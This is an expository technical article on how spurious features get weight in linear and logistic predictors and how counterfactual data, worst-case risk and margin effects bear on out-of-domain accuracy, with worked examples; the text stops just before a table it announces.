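# Spurious correlations in linear and logistic predictors: how they lower accuracy in new domains, and when counterfactual data restores it

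## Linear predictors, spurious features and changes of domain

A linear predictor computes a score by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. Linear regression, logistic regression and the last layer of most neural-network classifiers all work this way. The weights come from past data, so they reflect whatever correlated with the right answer in that data, including things that have no real bearing on it. Researchers call correlations with such things spurious. When a spurious correlation weakens or reverses in a new setting, the predictor loses accuracy and sometimes does worse than a coin toss.

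Large models also rely on spurious correlations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a model that answers questions about pictures. When a picture showed an object's usual context without the object, the model still reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases. Linear predictors are useful to study because one can work out by hand how the data determine the weights and how the weights lead to errors.

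### Scores, losses and risk

A linear predictor multiplies each feature in the input vector x by a weight and adds the results. If θ is the vector of weights, this sum is the score s = θ·x. When the label y is either +1 or −1, the predicted label is the sign of s. Logistic regression also turns s into a probability that y = +1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Squared error is (y − θ·x)². Log loss is log(1 + e^(−y θ·x)), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the correct label. A third measure counts predictions with the wrong sign. A prediction can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the true label is +1 and the score is 2.1. The sign is right, the probability is 0.89 and the log loss is only 0.12, but the squared error is 1.21 because squared error penalises a score for overshooting +1.

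A domain is a setting in which somebody collects data (a hospital, a website, a country), with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The risk R_e(θ) of a predictor with weights θ is its expected loss on examples from domain e. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. With enough data, that average comes close to the risk in the training domain, but not necessarily to the risk in other domains.

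*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Shuffling makes the two sets resemble each other and discards the information about which patterns stayed the same across sources. Testing this way therefore tends to hide how much accuracy a predictor would lose in a new domain by relying on spurious features.

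### An animal and its background

Most photographs of cows show grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that detecting grass therefore works well for finding cows, as long as the cows are on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment, in which a network trained to distinguish cows in green pastures from camels in deserts learns to classify the images by the colour of the landscape.

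The evidence behind the story is older and patchier than its fame suggests. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on a handful of pictures. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but for a cow on a beach its top five tags included water and seashore and no animal. The paper's main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras. A network misclassified 19% of images from the camera sites in its training data and 41% of images from new sites. Background can't be the whole explanation, because a new site also brings new lighting and camera angles. Even when the pictures were cropped to the animal, the error more than doubled, from 8% at familiar sites to 20% at new ones.

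Later benchmarks control the background more tightly. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 object classes against every background in a fixed list. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a dataset of four dog breeds. One version of the dataset ties breeds to backgrounds during training and swaps the pairings at test.

The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every domain considered. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training, but this relation can change at test time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats "core" and "invariant" as synonyms, other papers call core features "robust" or "causal", and spurious features are often called shortcuts.

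Beyond their differences in vocabulary, the papers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable affects both of the correlated variables. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, would reserve the term for third-variable cases. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the term because the label causes the unstable feature in their model, which makes the correlation causal. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call a feature spurious if its joint distribution with the label can change.

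Joshi and He's definition is the useful one for questions about risk, because the risk in a domain depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A causal link that reverses in a new domain therefore raises risk as much as a coincidental one that reverses. A non-causal correlation can also be stable enough to use for prediction, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* notes.

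### Causal models and changes of domain

Causal language is still the clearest way to describe what changes between domains. A structural causal model describes how data is generated. Each variable gets its value from a mechanism, which is a function of the variable's direct causes and a random noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example: X₁ is pure noise, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise. A new domain is the same model with some mechanisms replaced. For example, an intervention might fix X₂ at one million and leave the mechanism that produces Y from X₁ unchanged. Any predictor that puts weight on X₂ then fails badly, while a predictor that uses only X₁ is as accurate as before.

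Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) build their theory on this picture in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*. They assume that all domains share the same variables and noise distribution, and that only variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly, can have mechanisms that differ between domains. These differences can be arbitrarily large. The assumption rules out changes in how the label's causes behave, so it covers a cow that moves to the beach but not a population of cows that starts to look different.

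The shared noise can also be used to make two versions of the same example, by running a single draw of it through two versions of the recipe. Bai and colleagues call these two versions a counterfactual pair. In the cow case, the noise would determine the animal's pose and markings, and one recipe would put that animal on grass and the other on sand.

### How the correlation gets into the data

A spurious correlation can arise when a feature and the label share a common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider predicting whether shoppers will mark a product review as helpful. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also mark more reviews as helpful. The type of product drives both the tone of the review and its votes, so a cheerful tone predicts helpfulness without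 contributing to it. The correlation changes when the mix of products changes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) interprets the link between birds and their surroundings in the same way, with the bird's characteristics causing both its habitat and its label.

The label can also cause the feature. For MNLI, a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and had to write a second sentence to fit it. Many used "not", and Veitch and colleagues recount that negation words appear with the contradiction label far more often than they should. The label does cause the negation words here, but so do the annotators' habits, which could differ in another group of writers.

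Selection can correlate a feature with a label even when neither causes the other and they share no common cause. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, a number that most romantic comedies reach but only excellent horror films do. Horror then predicts a high rating in the dataset, even if the two are unrelated among films in general. Arjovsky and colleagues also attribute the correlation between animal and background in their cow and camel example to selection, since photographers chose where to take the pictures. Chance alone can produce a correlation too, because a small sample may not reflect its population, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

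Data from a single domain generally isn't enough to identify the core features. Bai and colleagues describe a chain in which one feature causes the label and the label causes another feature. Both features predict the label, and the data gives no indication that the second is the one that will change. Identifying the core features therefore requires data from several domains, an explicit assumption, or examples that show what should not matter.

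### The predictor with the best worst case

If the test domain is unknown, a natural aim is to do as well as possible in the least favourable one. Given a set of domains E, the robust predictor is the solution of

θ* = argmin over θ of [ max over e in E of R_e(θ) ].

The inner step finds the domain where the weights θ perform worst, and the outer step picks the weights that perform best in their worst domain. Arjovsky et al., Veitch et al. and Bai et al. all state versions of this problem, usually over all predictors rather than only linear ones.

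Whether the robust predictor uses the spurious feature depends largely on which domains are in the set E. If E contains domains where the spurious correlation reverses, the robust predictor may have to ignore the feature. If the correlation only weakens and never vanishes, the feature helps in every domain, and the worst-case solution will use it. A predictor that ignores the background is less accurate in every domain where the background would have been a good clue, usually including the training domain.

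### Two kinds of counterfactual example

People use "counterfactual" for two different additions to a training set. For example, a positive restaurant review might mention "tasty Mexican food". Changing this to "tasty Indian food" gives a label-preserving pair, which is two versions of one example that have the same label and differ only in spurious features. Changing it to "bland Mexican food" is a label-flipping edit, a minimal change to the core features that reverses the correct label.

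The "Indian food" swap comes from Veitch and colleagues, who use such changes to test whether a model's output moves when it shouldn't. Pairs can also come from images. Bai and colleagues suggest photographing the same dog on grass and on a paved road, or x-raying the same patient on two machines. The pair difference, δ, is one member of a pair minus the other. A linear predictor gives both members the same score exactly when θ·δ = 0, which is why pairs suit linear models so well. Under suitable conditions, enough pairs make the test risk equal the training risk. The spurious subspace consists of the directions in which examples move when only spurious features change. The diversity of a set of pairs is the number of independent directions it covers in that subspace.

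Kaushik and colleagues popularized label-flipping edits. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Joshi and He discuss an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two children are eating a pizza. The second says that they are eating something, and it no longer follows if an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also flip the label. The diversity of a set of edits therefore means how many of the core features they change.

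### A numerical example

The smallest useful case has one core feature and one spurious feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is y times a coefficient, plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the spurious feature's coefficient differs between domains.

| | Training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | y + noise | y + noise |
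| Spurious feature | 2y + noise | −2y + noise |
| Errors from the sign of the core feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Errors from the sign of the spurious feature alone | 2.3% | 97.7% |

This is a special case of the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, and Joshi and He use the same set-up with squared error. The 15.9% is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −1, in which case the noise pushes the core feature to the wrong side of zero. It is the same in both domains because neither the label nor the core feature's mechanism changes. The spurious feature predicts the label more reliably than the core feature in training, but at test it almost always indicates the wrong label.

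With these two domains as the set E, the robust predictor uses only the core feature. If the domains are pooled in equal parts, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time and disagrees half the time, so it carries no information about y, alone or combined with the core feature. No predictor can therefore have lower risk on the pooled data than the best core-only rule. A predictor's worst risk over the two domains is at least its average risk, which is its risk on the pooled data. The best core-only rule has the same risk in both domains, so its worst risk equals its average, and no predictor has a lower worst risk. Under log loss, this rule has weight 2 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. Under squared error, the best linear rule has weights ½ and 0. Both rules predict the same labels, so both err 15.9% of the time.

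An example with y = +1 and noise of 0.3 on the core feature and −0.4 on the spurious feature illustrates both kinds of counterfactual. Its input is (1.3, 1.6) in the training domain and (1.3, −2.4) in the test domain. These two inputs form a label-preserving pair with difference δ = (0, 4), so the condition θ·δ = 0 makes the weight on the spurious feature zero. A label-flipping edit of the training input moves the core feature two units towards the other class and leaves the spurious feature alone, which gives (−0.7, 1.6) with label −1. With that label and the same noise, the causal model would instead give (−0.7, −2.4) in the training domain. Because the edit keeps the spurious feature at 1.6, the training correlation points to the wrong label for the edited example.

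## Why the best-fitting predictor gives weight to a spurious feature

With unlimited training data, the best-fitting weights depend only on the training distribution and the loss function. (Small samples and penalties on large weights can change the result.) In the running example, these weights favour the spurious feature over the core one. The optimisation has still worked correctly, because no predictor that ignores the spurious feature does as well in the training domain.

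### The least-squares weights

Call the core feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂. Least squares picks the weights θ₁ and θ₂ that minimise the average of (y − θ₁x₁ − θ₂x₂)². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. This gives two conditions, called the normal equations:

E[x₁²]θ₁ + E[x₁x₂]θ₂ = E[x₁y]

E[x₁x₂]θ₁ + E[x₂²]θ₂ = E[x₂y]

In the training domain, x₁ is y plus noise and x₂ is 2y plus noise. Since y² is always 1 and both noise variances are 1, E[x₁²] = 1 + 1 = 2 and E[x₂²] = 4 + 1 = 5. The noise terms are independent of each other and of the label, so E[x₁x₂] = 2, E[x₁y] = 1 and E[x₂y] = 2. The equations become

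2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1

2θ₁ + 5θ₂ = 2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3θ₂ = 1, so the weights are 1/6 on the core feature and 1/3 on the spurious one. Joshi and He solve the same problem for any number of features. Their solution is Cov(x, x)⁻¹μ, where μ lists the features' coefficients. It generally puts weight on both core and spurious features.

The squared-error risk of these weights is 1 − (1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 2) = 1/6. The best core-only rule has risk 1/2, three times as high. The share of wrong labels falls by a larger factor, from 15.9% with the core feature alone to 1.3% with both features. The score has the same sign as x₁ + 2x₂, which equals 5y plus noise of variance 5, so the noise flips the sign only when it opposes y by more than √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations.

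### Logistic regression finds the same direction

Logistic regression models the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that y = +1 divided by the probability that y = −1. With two equally likely labels, the log-odds equal the log of the ratio between the density of the input under y = +1 and its density under y = −1. For a Gaussian feature with mean μy and variance σ², this log ratio is

[(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μx/σ².

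The squared terms cancel because the variance is the same for both labels, so the log-odds are linear in x. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive the weight 2μ/σ² for the core features in their version of the model. In the running example, the noise terms are independent, so the two features' contributions add up to log-odds of 2x₁ + 4x₂. A logistic regression can represent this exactly, and log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so the weights are 2 and 4.

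These weights are proportional to 1/6 and 1/3, so both methods predict the same labels and make the same 1.3% of errors. Under log loss, the core feature's weight is 2 with or without the spurious feature, because the spurious feature adds its own evidence. But under squared error, the core feature's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/6 when the spurious feature is added, because both features now contribute to a score that should be near +1 or −1.

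No rule, linear or otherwise, makes fewer errors in the training domain than this classifier, because the sign of the true log-odds always gives the more probable label. Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish it from the best classifier that uses only invariant features. Here, the invariant classifier's error rate on the training distribution is 14.6 percentage points higher.

### The rule of added information

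A feature gets weight when it carries information about the label that the other features don't. For least squares, we can make this exact by predicting x₂ from x₁ and keeping the remainder. In the running example, the best linear prediction of x₂ is x₁ itself, so the remainder is x₂ − x₁, which equals y plus the difference of the two noise terms. The remainder's covariance with the label is 1 and its variance is 3, and their ratio is the weight of 1/3. If the remainder were uncorrelated with the label, the weight would be zero, however strongly x₂ correlated with y.

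A feature that is uncorrelated with the label can also get a large weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives an example in which the first feature is the label plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the label exactly, though the second feature alone does not help predict it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may still need age to predict the disease from a reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) warns against reading such weights as measures of importance. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature is spurious.

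Sometimes a spurious feature gives no information about the label beyond what the core features give. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) calls the core features fully informative in that case, and argues that this holds for most datasets labelled by people. For example, someone labelling a handwritten digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour. But if the object in a photograph is blurred, the labeller may rely on the background, which then carries extra information about the label.

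A linear classifier fit by least squares can give weight to a spurious feature even when the core features fully determine the label. This happens when the spurious feature helps predict the part of the label that a *linear* function of the core features leaves unexplained. Suppose that the label is the sign of a standard Gaussian core feature and that the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance 1. The core feature determines the label completely, but a straight line can't reproduce the jump from −1 to +1. The spurious feature reduces the remaining error, and its least-squares weight is about 0.27.

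### Why the training distribution can't identify the spurious feature

In the training domain, both features are a multiple of the label plus noise, and they differ only in the multiple. If the feature with coefficient 2 were the animal's shape and the feature with coefficient 1 its background, the training examples and fitted weights would not change, but the weight of 1/3 would be on the feature that stays reliable. Joshi and He make this point about their version of the model, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the causal relations in theirs "a priori indistinguishable".

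Pooling data from several domains doesn't reveal which feature is spurious if nobody records which domain each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* and illustrate it with two binary features. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. One explanation is that the first matches 75% of the time in both domains, while the second matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Another is that the second matches 85% of the time in both domains, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If each domain supplies half the data, both explanations produce the same joint distribution of features and labels, but a different feature is spurious in each.

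Lin and colleagues then built both cases out of coloured handwritten digits. Ordinary training reached 86.4% training accuracy when colour was spurious and 86.3% when shape was. In the test data, where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy was 14.5% in the first case and 80.1% in the second. Colour matched the label more often than shape did in both training sets, so relying on colour gave higher training accuracy in both, but it carried over to the test data only when shape was the spurious feature. A method that tries to infer the domains from the pooled data showed the opposite pattern, with test accuracies of 67.2% and 17.8%. Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, received the true domain labels and scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

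The loss alone doesn't determine whether the spurious feature gets weight either. The same log loss that gives weights of 2 and 4 can give the spurious feature no weight on a different distribution. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proves this for a similar Gaussian model, after reweighting the examples so that those where the spurious feature agrees with the label have the same total weight as those where it disagrees. Choosing these example weights requires knowing which feature is spurious.

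### Measurement noise and causal direction

If spurious features get weight because they add information, making the core features less informative should increase that weight. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work this out for linear Gaussian models with one causal and one non-causal feature.

In the first model, a hidden variable z influences both features, and only the causal feature x₁ influences the label, with y = ax₁ plus noise. The non-causal feature x₂ correlates with y through z, but least squares gives it zero weight and gives x₁ weight a, because x₂ doesn't improve the prediction of y once x₁ is known. The noise in the label doesn't change this, because it is independent of x₂.

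This changes if the predictor sees only a noisy measurement of x₁. The measurement leaves some doubt about the true value, and x₂ reduces that doubt because it reflects the same hidden variable. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that measurement error can create dependences between variables that would be absent if everything were measured exactly. With every coefficient and every other variance set to 1, and measurement noise of variance s, the formulas of Kaushik and colleagues give

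weight on the causal feature = 3/(3 + 2s), weight on the non-causal feature = s/(3 + 2s).

Without measurement noise, the weights are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as s grows they approach 0 and 0.5.

In this model, when x₁ is measured exactly, the non-causal feature x₂ gets zero weight, so adding noise to x₂ has no effect. When both measurements are noisy, extra noise on x₂ moves weight back to x₁. With s = 1 and equal measurement noise on x₂, the weights become 0.625 on x₁ and 0.125 on x₂.

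In the second model, the label causes x₁, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words of the review. x₂ comes from a separate hidden trait that correlates with the label. x₂ gets weight even when both measurements are exact, because the random variation in x₁ leaves some doubt about the label, which x₂ helps to resolve. More noise on x₁ increases the relative weight of x₂, and more noise on x₂ reduces it. The running example behaves the same way, although its label causes both features directly.

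The causal direction therefore determines what the spurious feature can add. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) studies a case where the core features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features. Because the spurious features come after the label, they carry traces of its noise. If the label noise has variance η²core and the noise in the spurious features has variance η²spu, least squares gives the core direction a share η²spu/(η²core + η²spu) of the weight and the spurious direction the rest. When η²core = 1 and η²spu = 1/4, the spurious direction gets 80% of the weight.

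### Changing the noise in the running example

Changing only the variance of the core noise, and leaving everything else in the training domain alone, gives the following.

| Core noise variance | Least-squares weights (core, spurious) | Logistic weights (core, spurious) | Training errors, core feature alone | Training errors, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44, 0.22 | 8, 4 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
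| 1 | 0.17, 0.33 | 2, 4 | 15.9% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.38 | 0.5, 4 | 30.9% | 2.0% |

The logistic weight on the spurious feature stays at 4 throughout, because the evidence it provides hasn't changed. The core feature's weight shrinks from twice that to one eighth of it, so the predicted label depends more and more on the spurious feature. Training error barely reflects this change, rising only from 0.2% to 2.0%.

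Noise on the spurious feature instead lowers that feature's weight. If its variance rises from 1 to 4 while the core variance stays at 1, the least-squares weights become 1/3 on the core feature and 1/6 on the spurious one, and the training error rises to 7.9%. As the noise increases further, the spurious weight approaches zero, as *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) notes for its linear model.

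*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a logistic regression on synthetic data in which the spurious correlation held in nearly all examples. The core noise had variance 0.6 and the spurious noise 0.1. Average accuracy on the training data was 95.4%, but accuracy was 66.2% in the worst group, with groups defined by label and spurious attribute.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their predictions about noise on real text. They trained a linear support vector machine on 1,700 film reviews in which they had replaced certain words with random ones. When they replaced all the passages that human editors had revised to flip the label, accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.8% to 76.7%. On Yelp reviews it fell from 79.9% to 51.5%, close to chance. The remaining words evidently still predicted film ratings but were almost useless for predicting Yelp ratings.

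Replacing the other words is the harder test of the theory, since removing the most useful words would hurt almost any classifier. This replacement lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews and raised it by 1.5 points outside that domain, as expected from the linear model. For BERT, a neural language model, on natural language inference, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in the original domain and also lowered it elsewhere, by 2.3 to 5.5 points. Kaushik and colleagues call the step from linear Gaussian models to text speculative. They suggest that imperfectly learned representations act like noisy measurements, but their derivation doesn't establish this analogy.

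## How finite data, ridge penalties and gradient descent change that weight

With unlimited data, a predictor gives weight to a spurious feature when that feature carries information about the label that the core features lack. In many image tasks, the object's shape fully determines the label, so the background adds no further information. Trained classifiers still use the background because of the finite training set and the training procedure.

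Removing the noise from the core feature turns the running example into a task of this kind. The core feature then equals the label, so least squares gives it a weight of 1 and gives the spurious feature a weight of 0. In logistic regression, when some weights separate the training classes perfectly, log loss has no minimum, because doubling those weights always lowers it. Gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector, and Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that its direction approaches that of the largest-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This separator can also be defined as the weights with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares, for which y(θ·x) is at least 1 on every training example. That definition is easier to calculate with.

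In a training set of 20 examples, the spurious feature has a 63% chance of matching the label's sign every time. Suppose it does, and that its smallest absolute value is 0.5. The smallest weights that meet the condition are then 0.8 on the core feature and 0.4 on the spurious one. In the test domain, where the spurious feature is −2y plus noise, the two contributions cancel on average, so the predictor is wrong on half the examples, while a predictor using only the core feature would make no errors.

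A single training example with the wrong sign on its spurious feature would have prevented this. Any nonzero spurious weight would then require a core weight above 1, so the smallest weights would be 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start from the same observation about a dataset with four distinct points, where the core feature equals the label and the spurious feature is +B or −B. As long as all four combinations occur, the largest-margin separator ignores the spurious feature, however rare the contradicting examples are.

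Results differ for image data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained largest-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear rule to separate the classes, and added one spurious feature with two possible values. Accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the share of training examples in which this feature agreed with the label rose from 50% towards 100%.

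To find out why, they studied only tasks that should be easy. The core features determine the label and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes two values in training, has its own coordinate, and is independent of the core features once the label is known. These conditions rule out the explanations in the previous section but leave two mechanisms.

### Geometric skew

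Training examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. In the four-point dataset, the core feature separates every example equally well, but real images vary, and those close to the boundary need larger weights to reach a score of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight norm needed to fit a training set using only the core features grows with the number of examples, both for digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They don't prove that this must happen, but they suspect it does because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

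A small minority group is therefore cheap to fit. Let M be the norm of the smallest core-only weights that fit the whole training set, and m the norm of the smallest ones that fit the minority group without putting any majority example on the wrong side. There is an alternative to paying M:

1. Put weight 1/B on the spurious feature. This alone gives every majority example the required score of 1.
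2. The same weight pushes every minority example 1 unit the wrong way. Doubling the core weights that fit the minority group gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is enough.

The squared norm of this solution is 4m² + 1/B². If that is less than M², the core-only solution does not have the smallest norm, so the largest-margin separator uses the spurious feature.

The argument also shows by how much. If the spurious feature contributes Bθ₂ to a majority example's score, the core features must contribute at least 1 − Bθ₂, and doing so across the whole training set costs a norm of at least (1 − Bθ₂)M. Since the total can't exceed the norm of the alternative above,

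Bθ₂ ≥ 1 − √(4m² + 1/B²)/M.

Nagarajan and colleagues summarise their result for B = 1 in a looser form that depends only on the ratio m/M:

1 − 2√(m/M) ≤ θ₂ ≤ M/m − 1.

The gap between m and M is called a geometric skew. As the minority group shrinks, m/M approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the score by about 2, which changes the predicted label if the score was only 1. When the groups are equally hard to fit, m/M is 1 and the upper bound is 0.

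Two features are enough to see this happen. Suppose the core feature always has the label's sign, but its size varies between 0.5 and 3, with the same distribution in both groups. The majority group is large and includes examples of size 0.5. The minority group has only a few examples, and the smallest happens to be 2. With B = 1, the conditions are

0.5θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1 and 2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1.

The core-only solution has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, with a norm of 2. The smallest solution has θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.6, with a norm of 1. It fits all the training data, but it misclassifies a test example with core feature 0.5 and a reversed spurious feature, because the score toward the correct label is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If additional minority examples included one with a core feature of size 0.5, the smallest solution would be θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0. The looser bounds, which Nagarajan and colleagues didn't aim to make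 tight, only place θ₂ between 0 and 3.

If we know which examples belong to the minority group, we can also correct the skew by requiring higher scores for them. Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the minority examples' scores by a small constant before comparing them with the margin. In the two-feature case, a constant of ¼ reduces the spurious weight to zero.

Their cleanest test on real measurements used a linear classifier and records of people's habits, height, weight and obesity level. On the original data, the feature for using public transport made up 0.8% of the weight vector's norm, and test accuracy was perfect. They then drew a biased training set in which this feature agreed with the label in 581 examples and disagreed in 10. Its share of the norm rose to 12%. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label, but 57.2% where it disagreed.

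The image experiments, also from 2020, used neural networks, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In one, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 pictures and matched the colours to the classes in half the training data. Accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the correlation changed. In another, about 99.9% of the cat and dog training pictures were bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal, so the tint was not correlated with the class. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test picture was greenish. Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. A pattern in that difference can therefore separate cats from dogs in nearly all the training data but indicate the wrong animal in the greenish test pictures. The drop was smaller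 when 10% of the training pictures were greenish, as one would expect if a larger minority group is harder to fit.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can leave weight on a spurious feature even when the largest-margin separator has none, because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the four-point dataset with B = 1, let p be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. All scores start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first update, which moves the weights along the average of yx. That average is 1 for the core feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the spurious one. At p = 0.9, the spurious weight is therefore 80% of the core weight after the first update. As the scores grow, the gradients shrink, and later updates reduce this ratio more and more slowly.

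Nagarajan and colleagues solve the case exactly for the exponential loss e^(−yθ·x), which behaves much like log loss once the scores are large. If t is the training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, for very small steps), then

θ₁ + θ₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and θ₁ − θ₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.9 this gives the following weights.

| Training time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
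|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight never falls. It rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 here, and becomes less important only because the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of t. Getting the ratio down to 0.01 would take a training time of about 10⁴⁸. For the whole class of easy tasks, provided that there is no geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Up to constants, it lies between

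ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln t.

Both expressions are zero at p = ½ and increase with p, so a stronger correlation lasts longer.

In the four-point case, this leftover weight causes no errors if the spurious feature only changes sign, because the core weight is always larger. At t = 1,000, the spurious feature would have to be more than 5.8 times its training size to outweigh the core feature and cause errors. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore varied both the size and the sign of the spurious feature in their tests on images.

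To separate this mechanism from geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated training examples. Duplicating an example doesn't move the largest-margin separator, but it changes the average loss that gradient descent minimizes. They made one version of every image for each value of the spurious feature, then duplicated the versions that agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. For both digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust than those trained on the balanced data. Even the balanced CIFAR-10 network wasn't fully robust, and the researchers suspect causes specific to neural networks.

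*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the early phase in a small neural network. The label depends on whether two binary features agree, which no linear rule on those features can express. Early in training, the network's weight on a spurious feature that tracks the label directly grows exponentially and dominates its weights on the other features. As the number of input dimensions increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. The full result assumes that the minority group's share of the data shrinks towards zero, but the analysis of the early phase doesn't need this assumption.

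### Ridge regression and its trade-off

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² on the weights θ to the average squared error. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse it for data with many core and spurious features. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, so the spurious features add no information about it once the core features are known. To measure how much a fitted model still relies on the spurious features, they replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, keep its spurious features, and compute the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. In their illustration, C measures whether the output still tracks "boat" when only the background comes from the boat picture.

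Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, least squares is right on average, so the spurious weights and C average zero. A penalty changes this. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them, and let the label be the core feature plus noise. The weights that minimise the penalised loss with unlimited data are

θ₁ = (1 − ρ² + λ)/D, θ₂ = λρ/D, where D = (1 + λ)² − ρ²,

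and C = ρθ₂. The spurious weight is positive for every λ above zero (if ρ is positive), because splitting a weight between two correlated features lowers the sum of squares. A weight of 1 on one feature costs 1, while ½ on each of two costs only ½.

The penalty is still worth having when data are scarce. It pulls the weights away from their true values, which raises the expected in-domain loss, but it also makes them less sensitive to label noise, which lowers it. For small λ the increase is proportional to λ² and the decrease to λ, so a small enough penalty always lowers the loss overall. The table is for ρ = 0.8, label noise of variance 1 and 20 training examples whose feature covariances match the population's. Its last column is the expected in-domain squared error minus that of the true weights.

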